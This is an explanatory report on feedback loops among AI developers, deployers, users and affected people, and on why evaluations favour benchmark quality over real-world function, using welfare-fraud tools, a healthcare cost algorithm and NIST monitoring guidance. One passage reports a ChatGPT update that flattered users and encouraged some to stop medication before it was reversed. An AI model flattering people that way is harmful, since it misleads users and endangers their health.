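# Feedback between AI developers, users and affected people: finding out whether deployed systems do what they are meant to do

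## The people involved and the steps of a feedback loop

Feedback on an AI system is information, received by someone who can change the system, about how it behaves in use and how that affects people. It becomes a loop when that person or organisation acts on it and later information shows whether the action helped. Hospitals use AI to write up consultations, banks use it to score loan applications, public agencies use it to select benefit claims for checking, and a general-purpose chatbot may do many kinds of task. Somebody chose a purpose for each of these uses, and a system can give correct answers without serving that purpose.

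### The four parties

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, a bank or a public agency. A user operates the system or reads its output directly. An affected person is someone whose life changes because of the system, whether or not they use it or know it exists.

Lawyers and researchers categorize the people involved slightly differently. In Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which lists the Act's definitions, the closest term to "developer" is "provider". An individual can be a "deployer", but not when using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a person asking a chatbot for a recipe at home is a user and not a deployer. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) divides the supply side into hosts, which make models available to others, and application providers, which build products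 on those models. When these are separate companies, a complaint about the product may have to pass through both before it reaches anyone who can change the model.

One party can hold several roles. The city of Amsterdam both developed and deployed Smart Check, a system for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Journalists reconstructed its history in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine is both a user and an affected person. Other people have a role they never chose. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, count the loved ones of ChatGPT users among the people a chatbot may affect, and loan applicants among those a lending algorithm affects. Loan applicants choose to apply, but have no say in how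 the bank scores their applications.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes how users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are moving from operating the system to watching it. Users who see less of the work as a result can give less feedback on it.

### A tool that flags benefit claims

Suppose a company sells a city a tool that reads each new benefit claim and flags those likely to contain an error. The company is the developer and the city's benefits agency is the deployer. The user is a caseworker who sees the flag and decides whether to send the claim for a full review. The affected person is the claimant, who waits for the money during any review, often without knowing why.

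The agency bought the tool to catch more claims that would pay the wrong amount and to delay fewer people who are owed what they claimed. This is the tool's intended function, meaning the real-world result the deployer wants from it for stated people in a stated setting.

Output quality is how well the outputs meet a standard, such as accuracy, regardless of their consequences. The developer tries the tool on 1,000 past claims that caseworkers have already reviewed, and it labels 920 of them correctly. Reliability is how consistently the tool performs across repeated tries, inputs and time. The developer runs every claim ten times, reorders the fields on the form and repeats the test a month later, and the label stays the same for 99 claims in 100. These results suggest that the agency has bought a good product. The agency then compares the first year of use with the year before.

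| | Year before the tool | First year with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims sent for review | 300 | 500 |
| Reviews that found any fault | 150 | 400 |
| Reviews that changed the amount paid | 90 | 60 |
| Claimants delayed with no change in payment | 210 | 440 |

The share of reviews that find a fault has risen from 50% to 80%, so the flags look excellent in live use too. Yet the agency now catches a third fewer wrong payments and delays more than twice as many people for nothing. The cause lies in what the developer taught the tool to predict. Past reviews recorded whether the reviewer found a fault, and most faults were missing signatures or out-of-date letters, which are common, easy to predict and usually irrelevant to the amount. Caseworkers, meanwhile, have time for about 500 reviews a year. The flags fill that time, and claims that would once have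 gone to review on a caseworker's own suspicion no longer do. (One year against another is a weak comparison, since the mix of claims may have changed, but the agency would be unwise to ignore it.)

A system can also have high average quality without being reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in only 85.8% of groups. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right in about 61% of groups, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. In a benefits office, a system's errors might cluster on particular kinds of claimant.

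*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, to include how well a system copes with disturbances, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how severe its failures are. Its measure of consistent outcomes is narrower and shows why reliability alone is not enough to show that a system works. The measure is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed, 0.64 if nine in ten succeed, and a perfect 1 if every run fails, so a tool that wrongly flags the same claimant every time counts as wholly consistent.

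### Evaluation before and after deployment

Evaluation before deployment tests a system on past, invented or simulated cases, or with volunteers, while nobody's benefit depends on the output. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system after it has entered at least partial real use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare systems on equal terms; the developer's 1,000 past claims amount to a small one. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) place benchmarks among the methods for first-order questions, which are about the immediate output. They recommend other methods for second-order questions, which are about what follows from use over time. One is field testing, in which evaluators observe people working with a system over several sessions.

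Three further terms describe what went wrong in the benefits office. A proxy is an easily measured quantity used in place of the one that matters, as "the reviewer found a fault" was used in place of "the amount was wrong". Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome used to check an output. The agency has it only for claims that somebody reviewed, so its records don't show which unreviewed payments were wrong. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept its makers say it measures. The 92% score has poor construct validity as a measure of skill at finding wrong payments, though it is a fair measure of agreement with past reviewers.

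The EU AI Act has a concept close to intended function. It defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so accuracy on a test set would not count as performance in itself. But the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider could specify only "flags claims for review", without mentioning the agency's own reason for buying the tool.

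Amsterdam's Smart Check is the nearest real counterpart to the hypothetical tool. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city wrote that it wanted to investigate fewer residents who were entitled to assistance and to keep people from building up debts. Its staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using earlier investigators' findings as the ground truth. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model built this way would inherit historic biases. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through it in 2023, and a person also reviewed each one. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the model flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, although the aim was to flag fewer, and was no better at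 finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. An early version had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. The team corrected this bias before the pilot, but the live version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) justified a housing benefit algorithm with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases involved a wrong payment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that after three years of use the figure had fallen to one in three, and needless checks had cost about £4.4 million. One in three might still be better than choosing claims at random, but the figures include no such comparison. Amsterdam's evidence is stronger because caseworkers there judged the same applications as the algorithm.

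### The loop in order

The steps of the loop are to state the system's purpose, observe its use and outcomes, collect and combine reports, make a decision, change or withdraw the system, and reply to the people who reported. *AI RMF Core* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers most of these steps. NIST also warns that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often can't fully see or control the other parts. The loop can therefore stall at any step, and the harm may fall on people other than those who stalled it.

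The deployer is mainly responsible for stating the system's purpose, because it knows why it wanted the system. The developer knows what it built and tested the system for, and claimants know how a six-week delay affects them. NIST asks organisations to document intended purposes along with the setting and expected users. A deployer that states a vague purpose, such as "greater efficiency", can block every later step, because no result could contradict it. Amsterdam set two tests for its Smart Check pilot, whether the system was free of bias and whether it performed better than human caseworkers, so it could tell that the system had failed.

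No one person or organisation can observe both how a system is used and what results. In the benefits example, the developer may hold a log of every flag if the tool runs on its servers, and the agency holds the payment records. But only the caseworker knows whether she read the claim or just followed the flag, and only the claimant knows whether the rent went unpaid. Stein and Dunlop add that even developers, hosts and application providers have only partial information, and that privacy and commercial interests limit what they share.

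Either organisation can withhold information from outsiders. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom of information requests about the DWP's automated fraud detection and found that the department had fully answered seven and partly answered 24. It usually refused on the ground that fraudsters could use the information to game the system. This concern has some merit for the factors a model weighs, but much less for totals such as the number of reviews that changed a payment. In Denmark, the contractor NNIT cited confidentiality when Amnesty International's researchers asked about its agreement with the country's benefits authority, as they recount in an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

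Reports come from users and affected people, who know things that no log contains. But people can only report on a system if they know it exists. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents, described in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 93% had heard of driverless cars and only 18% knew of AI in welfare benefit assessments. Whoever runs the reporting channel also decides who may use it. Dai and colleagues note that this can be the developer, the deployer or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. If the channel is a feedback button on the caseworker's screen, claimants can't use it. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), a rule for AI tools in the state government, calls for a channel open to both employees and the public. NIST asks for a way to report problems and a way to appeal outcomes. These serve different purposes,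 since an appeal can correct one claimant's payment without stopping the tool from flagging the next claimant for the same missing signature.

Combining reports turns complaints into evidence about the system. Dai and colleagues point out that one bad experience need not mean the system is at fault, but many similar ones may. To interpret the reports, the body that receives them also needs to know how many claims the tool flagged. Thirty complaints about paperwork delays are more worrying if the tool flagged 50 claims than if it flagged 500. Only the agency, or perhaps the developer, has that count, so an outside charity can collect complaints but may be unable to work out a rate. An agency can also unintentionally hide any pattern by settling each complaint separately and closing the file.

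NIST calls for someone to determine whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether deployment should proceed, which takes authority as well as evidence. In Amsterdam, a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which had objected from the start, could influence the design of the experiment but had no power to stop it. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment should end, but the city went ahead. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although members of the project team wanted more time, about a year by the project manager's estimate.

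Who can carry out a decision depends on the decision. The benefits agency can tell caseworkers to ignore flags about signatures, or switch the tool off, without asking anyone, unless its contract says otherwise. Retraining the tool to predict when a payment amount is wrong requires the developer's cooperation and the agency's payment records. With a chatbot, the developer may be the only one who can make a change for all users. OpenAI, for example, reversed an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, about a week after users began to complain in public that it flattered them and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. Feedback can also change what developers test. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand. Developers who learn this from monitoring can start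 to test whether code is readable as well as whether it runs.

Withdrawing a system has a drawback, because whatever replaces it may also be flawed. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, according to the city's own analysis.

The last step, telling people who reported a problem what was decided, takes the least work, because the deployer usually has their contact details and knows what it decided. It is probably also the easiest to skip, since the deployer can block it by doing nothing. NIST asks organisations to communicate incidents and errors to affected communities. Oregon's standard form has an optional email field so that staff can ask further questions, but the state requires only higher-risk uses to let a user take an issue to a person for review and response. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register marks Smart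 Check as out of use, but it gives no results from the pilot and still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. A claimant who read the entry would not learn why the city stopped using Smart Check, and one who had complained would have little reason to think the complaint mattered or to send another.

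## Why evaluation measures quality and reliability more often than function

The developer of the benefits tool could score its flags on 1,000 past claims in an afternoon, but the agency needed a year of payment records to learn that it was catching fewer wrong payments. Published evaluations also measure quality and reliability more often than function. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered any wider context. Evaluators have since built more realistic tests, but most of the reasons for the imbalance remain.

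*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) collects many of those reasons from people who work with AI. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people from a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments and extracts from the papers by theme. The resulting catalogue lists what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

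### Late outcomes and missing answers

A scorer can judge an output as soon as it exists. The outcome of using it may take months to appear, and by then other things will have changed too. Attendees at the NIST workshops said that some kinds of performance only show up over long periods. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a study, even one exempt from the rules on human subjects. Money isn't always the obstacle. Weidinger and colleagues note that running HELM, a large set of tests for language models, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. A small field study might cost no more, but unlike HELM, it would require waiting to see what happened to people.

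Even after the wait, developers may not get the correct answer. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that labels for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable, and the benefits agency never learns which unreviewed payments were wrong. Predictive policing is even harder to check. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that accurate data on when and where crimes occur does not exist and never will, partly because victims report crimes at different rates and police find more crime where they patrol. A developer can still get a precise score by testing such a system against recorded crime, but that score measures how well the system predicts police records.

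### Many settings, and little view of them

A system that does its job in one place may not do it in another. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model, for example, but it was poorly calibrated when outside researchers tested it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that teachers who plan lessons with a model use it very differently from programmers who write code with it. One attendee at a NIST workshop said it was hard to build monitoring into a platform because every use had its own metrics.

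A developer can run a benchmark once and show the score to every customer, but a study of whether a benefits tool serves one city is mainly useful to that city. The developer therefore has less reason to fund the study, and the city may not have the staff to do it.

Developers also see little of what happens after a sale. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or hears about it from customers, and then shares the information. Deployers may not be free to share it, because activity logs can contain personal data or because of commitments to business customers. Deployers can miss some use themselves, since employees sometimes use AI at work through personal accounts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may leave no central record of use.

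### What competition rewards

Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which developers release models quickly and try to post the best scores on widely used benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for one of the company's AI models, is typical of that race. Its table lists results on 14 tests for the model, two others from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google, so buyers can compare them directly, although some scores are missing. Field studies would be much harder to compare because each would involve different staff, customers and records, and rivals could use a company's frank findings in their own advertising. Buyers also reinforce the reliance on benchmarks. Weidinger and colleagues found benchmark scores in procurement guidelines as well as in marketing.

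A score that determines sales also becomes a target. Attendees at the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data is easiest to get. Neither problem is specific to AI. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which engineered diesel cars to do better in emissions tests than on the road.

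Deployers have their own reasons not to check whether a system works. Attendees said that developers had no incentive to build monitoring unless customers would pay for it, and that developers and deployers have little obligation to worry about harm to other people. A public body may also have staked its reputation on a system. Raji and colleagues describe how an Indiana governor with a $1.4 billion contract persisted with automated welfare decisions although denials of applications rose by 54%. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition even though a pilot to test it had a reported error rate of 100%.

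### The assumption that systems work

Critics of AI can neglect function too. Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that scholars and policymakers usually debate the ethics of a system without first asking whether it works. They call this the functionality assumption. For example, auditors of hiring software mostly check that its selection rate for each protected group is at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. They rarely check whether it picks good employees, so software that chose applicants at random would usually pass.

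Raji and colleagues found functionality hard to define. Fitness for the intended use is an incomplete definition because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the seller's claims is also incomplete, because the seller may have promised too little to solve the buyer's problem. A definition based on the expectations of everyone concerned would cover most of AI ethics. So they classified failures instead. They started with a repository of over 800 incidents and controversies, compiled with the help of journalists, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They then tagged each case with a cause, merged and revised the tags, and arrived at ten types of failure in four groups.

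| Group | Types of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Software meant to infer criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
| Deployment failures | Poor robustness; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
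| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

Better benchmarks would catch some of these failures. For instance, a test with more varied inputs can expose poor robustness. But software that supposedly detects criminality from faces could score well if the test labels came from the same arrest records as its training data, and the Las Vegas software may have worked well with proper photographs.

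The repository over-represents failures that somebody noticed and that did enough harm to report. A system that made no difference to anyone would probably not be in it. It is also impossible to calculate a failure rate from 283 incidents without knowing how many systems were in use.

Parts of the 2022 argument are out of date. Raji and colleagues thought it extremely premature to worry about very capable AI, and models have improved enormously since. Policy has also changed. They had already counted US guidance on medical software and the draft EU AI Act as partial exceptions to the assumption. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which Raji helped write, lists functionality problems in products under a separate heading among the risks.

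### NIST's six categories of monitoring

An organisation can monitor a system after deployment and still not find out whether it does what it is meant to do. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which would lead to roughly these questions about the benefits tool.

| Category | What it asks about a system | A question for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it continue to work as intended? | Are the flags as accurate as they were at launch? |
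| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does a flag appear whenever a caseworker opens a claim? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for the people who use it? | Do caseworkers understand why the tool flagged a claim? |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Could an outsider alter the flags? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | May the agency use claimants' data in this way? |
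| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Are delays pushing claimants across the city into debt? |

Rao and colleagues define functionality monitoring as measuring a system's functions, capabilities and features, for example to ensure that it "continues to work as intended". The word "continues" implies that the system once worked as intended. A monitor based on that definition might compare the benefits tool's flags this year with its flags at launch. If eight in ten reviews found a fault in both periods, the monitor would report no drift (change in data or performance over time), and the agency would go on missing wrong payments. Vadlamani and colleagues also interpret functionality monitoring narrowly, as an extension of benchmark testing into live use.

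The rest of the NIST document is broader. Rao and colleagues also want monitoring to reveal unexpected consequences, and the two gaps they list under functionality bear on whether a system ever worked. Practitioners lack systematic ways to compare models, and they lack baselines and thresholds for deciding when a departure from the baseline calls for action. The agency would have seen its problem if it had compared the tool's results with a baseline from before the tool arrived, such as the 90 wrong payments caseworkers had caught without it. The barriers listed under the same heading are the difficulty of detecting drift, the difficulty of finding good ground truth and the effort of tracking performance for long enough. Attendees seemed more interested in how to measure functionality than in what to measure, although elsewhere they complained that it was often unclear what to monitor.

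Much of what an agency would need to know about a system's purpose falls under human factors, where Rao and colleagues list five gaps. Researchers have done too little work on how people and AI systems influence each other. They also have a limited understanding of what users intend or perceive, how users behave with a system, and who the users are. One attendee remarked that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. The fifth gap is that organisations make too little use of telemetry, the data that a system automatically sends back about its use. Rao and colleagues list one barrier under human factors, which is the effort of collecting and interpreting users' feedback.

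Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected the topic. Yet their definition of human factors gives high-quality outputs and transparency as examples and does not mention whether users achieved what they set out to do. Claimants, who never use the tool, fit better under large-scale impacts, but 440 needless delays in one city may be too few to count. People in their position also had little part in the discussion. The roles recorded for the largest workshop range from computing providers to academic researchers and do not include affected people.

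### Twenty-eight cases of good scores and poor results

Mondal and Bhardwaj argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) that neglecting function has caused real problems. They list 28 cases from education, software engineering, healthcare and law in which, they say, a system did well on a benchmark but badly at what mattered. They attribute the gap to three failures.

Proxy displacement means treating a convenient metric as a measure of the real goal without evidence that it is one. The benefits tool is one example. Another is a healthcare algorithm that ranked patients for extra help by their predicted healthcare costs. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Without the bias, 46.5% of automatically enrolled patients would have been Black, rather than 17.7%.

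Temporal collapse is mistaking performance in the moment for a lasting gain. For example, mental-health chatbots have reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but systematic reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of benefit at longer follow-up. Similarly, when students hand in better work with an AI's help, it is easy to assume they have learned more.

Distributional concealment occurs when a good average hides failure among particular people or in particular places. Personalised learning software may raise the average test score while doing much less for weaker students than for stronger ones. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose addressing all three failures by measuring utility, which is how much using the system changes what a person can do.

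They do not explain how they chose the cases, and they count 28 in the abstract, 25 in the main discussion and 24 in the caption of the table that lists them. The table has 24 without its four legal cases, which were probably added late. They match 20 of the 28 to a failure, and list the healthcare algorithm under two failures. Although their subject is generative AI, the list includes heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care and scores for predicting reoffending and screening tenants. One of the education cases is inferred from memory experiments published in 2006 and 2011, before students had chatbots. Another case, on medical models that invent facts, rests on evidence from benchmarks.

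The better-documented cases show that a system can score well and still produce poor results, and the healthcare algorithm shows in some detail how this happens. Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap between scores and results systematic, but their list can't support that because they picked cases that had a gap. Twenty-eight failures would be alarming among 40 deployments but not among 40,000. To estimate how often the gap occurs, researchers would need a sample of deployments chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

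### The case for measuring quality

Developers of general-purpose models can fairly object that their products have no single function. Weidinger and colleagues accept that open-ended design makes it hard to define what an evaluation should measure, but they criticise falling back on something as vague as "general intelligence". The objection is much weaker for deployers. A bank that installs a chatbot to settle complaints has given it a function, and can count how many customers come back with the same complaint. Developers can't study every use of a model, but they could start with the uses they advertise. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 on its page for financial analysis, among other things, and researchers could study whether analysts who use it make better decisions.

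Another defence is that a system can't be useful unless its output is good. If the benefits tool had labelled only half of the past claims correctly, the agency could have rejected it before any claimant waited for money. Mondal and Bhardwaj agree that benchmark performance is necessary wherever a system has serious consequences, but say it is not sufficient.

A high benchmark score isn't even necessary if the benchmark uses the wrong standard. Suppose a rival tool ignored missing signatures, and so agreed with past reviewers on only 700 of the 1,000 claims. It would lose the developer's test by 70% to 92%. But if 40% of the claims it flagged had the wrong amount, the agency would catch 200 wrong payments in its 500 reviews a year instead of 60.

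Newer benchmarks address part of the criticism by using work that someone paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agree with one another more than 94% of the time. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues found detailed checklists inadequate because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

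Scores on the index have risen fast. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score is similar on another benchmark of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of 122 tasks.

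These scores are much better evidence of usefulness than a high exam mark, but the testing still ends when the work is delivered. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require interaction with other people and work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, where the client has to wait to see whether a website gets more visitors. Quick, repeatable scoring requires exclusions like these, which mean that the index measures output quality, though by a demanding standard. An animated logo may fulfil most of its function once the client accepts it. But a client who commissions a data analysis wants to use it to make a better decision, and may accept a polished analysis even if it makes the decision worse.

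The index is also a strong argument for quick tests. If researchers had spent a year from October 2025 studying the leading agent in a workplace, they would have studied a system that could complete 2.5% of the projects. A month after they finished, Anthropic announced one that could complete 41.3%. Much of what they had learned about the agent would be out of date. Their findings about the workplace might last longer, because a better model does not correct a badly chosen target. For example, a more capable successor to the benefits tool, trained on the same past reviews, would still look for missing signatures, and would be even better at finding them.

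## Turning an intended purpose into something measurable

Like the benefits tool, the healthcare algorithm that ranked patients for extra care by predicted costs had the wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced the effects in unusual detail because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later records.

### An accurate model with the wrong target

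The extra care includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments for patients with complex conditions. It is expensive, so health systems use risk scores to help decide who gets it. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year in the United States. The algorithm in the study uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital that supplied the data automatically marked patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

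The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately would understate how ill Black patients were. The likely reasons for their lower costs include barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination.

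To find out how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They then tested the models on a held-out third of the data.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients among its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
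| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group almost doubles from the first model to the last, but a developer who looked only at the first two columns of results might have thought the choice of target mattered little.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

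Cost was a defensible choice because the care programmes are partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The 84% describes the model's predictions and doesn't show that any patient received better care. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. Health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most and assume these are those with the greatest needs, but some very ill patients may have problems that an extra nurse can't do much about.

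### From a broad concept to a number

Social scientists have for decades measured things that have no agreed unit, such as democracy and ideology. In their paper *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to the evaluation of generative AI. The method starts with a background concept, which is everything people might understand by a term. Evaluators narrow this to an explicit definition, build an instrument based on that definition, and use it to take measurements.

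The benefits agency could apply this to needless delay. A caseworker might count only delays the agency could have avoided, while a claimant might count any week without money for rent. The first step, systematisation, is to choose one definition and link it to things someone can observe. The agency might define needless delay as the extra days a claimant waits because of a review that leaves the payment unchanged. The variables it would then need to record, called indicators, are the number of extra days and whether the payment changed. It would also need a rule for combining them, such as adding up the extra days from every review that left the payment unchanged.

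The second step, operationalisation, is to build the instrument. The agency might write a database query, with rules for when the waiting starts and how long a claim normally takes without a review. Other concepts need human judgment. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. The indicators are counts of phrases that, for instance, equate a group with an animal or a disease. Evaluators have to decide whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers will count the phrases, then write guidelines for them and run pilot studies.

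The third step, application, is to choose the cases and run the instrument on them. If each review that changed nothing added 42 days, claimants lost a total of 8,820 days in the year before the tool and 18,480 in its first year.

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets more people take part. Claimants can argue about whether a one-week wait should count, but few could find a mistake in a database query. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go from a broad concept to an instrument without first defining the concept precisely. Crowdworkers for two widely used stereotyping tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, received only high-level definitions. They had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype, and may have disagreed with each other.

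The final step, interrogation, is to check whether the measure is valid. Wallach and colleagues list seven checks.

| Check | Question about the delay measure |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look reasonable to caseworkers and claimants? |
| Content validity | Does it cover what matters, including claimants who gave up during a review? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with waiting times that claimants recorded themselves? |
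| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things, such as how busy the office was? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it confirm what is already known, for example that people complain more after long waits? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related events, such as rent arrears? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people start to use it? |

These checks can reveal a fault in the definition or in the instrument. In the example of demeaning text, disabled people might object that the list of phrases leaves out calling them "inspirational", which is a fault in the definition. A software bug that drops one indicator from the total is a fault in the instrument. The last check covers side effects. If the agency judged its managers by the delay measure, they could alter payments by trivial amounts so that the delays no longer counted as needless.

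Medical cost would pass some of these checks as a measure of health, because sicker patients generally cost more. It does badly on content validity, since cost also depends on whether people can get care. A convergent check exposes the problem if evaluators run it separately for each race. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with laboratory results and other clinical measures, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than White patients with the same scores.

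The seven checks don't produce a pass mark, and Wallach and colleagues concede that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough, although they want stronger evidence where the stakes are high. A measure that works in one setting also needs checking in any new one. They support their method with examples, not a comparison with ordinary evaluations, so it is plausible but unproven that the extra work leads to better deployment decisions.

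### Utility as a change in what people can do

Even a valid measure of delay doesn't show how much of the delay the tool caused. Mondal and Bhardwaj, who collected the 28 deployment cases, define utility as a difference:

U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t)

Here u is a stakeholder, G is that person's goal, y is the AI system with its outputs, D is the setting and t is the time when the effect is measured. C is the person's capability to achieve the goal, expressed as a vector, or list, of separate indicators such as speed, decision quality and retained skill. U is therefore a list of changes rather than a single score.

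Mondal and Bhardwaj write mainly about people who interact with a system, but the same subtraction works for claimants, who never see the tool. The table below adds invented results to the example of the agency's first year. The year before, 80% of all claimants received their money within two weeks, so the table uses 80% as the "before" value for both groups of claimants. The table leaves out the 60 people whose payments changed after a review.

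| Person and goal | Indicator | Before | After | Utility, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers: keep up with new claims | Claims screened on the day they arrive | 50% | 90% | +40 |
| Caseworkers: recognise wrong payments | Wrong payments spotted in a set of old claims, without the tool | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| 9,500 claimants with no review: get paid on time | Paid within two weeks | 80% | 90% | +10 |
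| 440 claimants flagged and reviewed for nothing: get paid on time | Paid within two weeks | 80% | 0% | −80 |

Caseworkers are much faster with the tool but have become slightly worse at spotting wrong payments on their own. Most claimants benefit from the quicker screening, but 440 waited weeks longer for money they were owed. The average over all 9,940 claimants is still (9,500 × 10 − 440 × 80) ÷ 9,940, or about +6 points, so an agency that published only this figure could say that the tool helps claimants.

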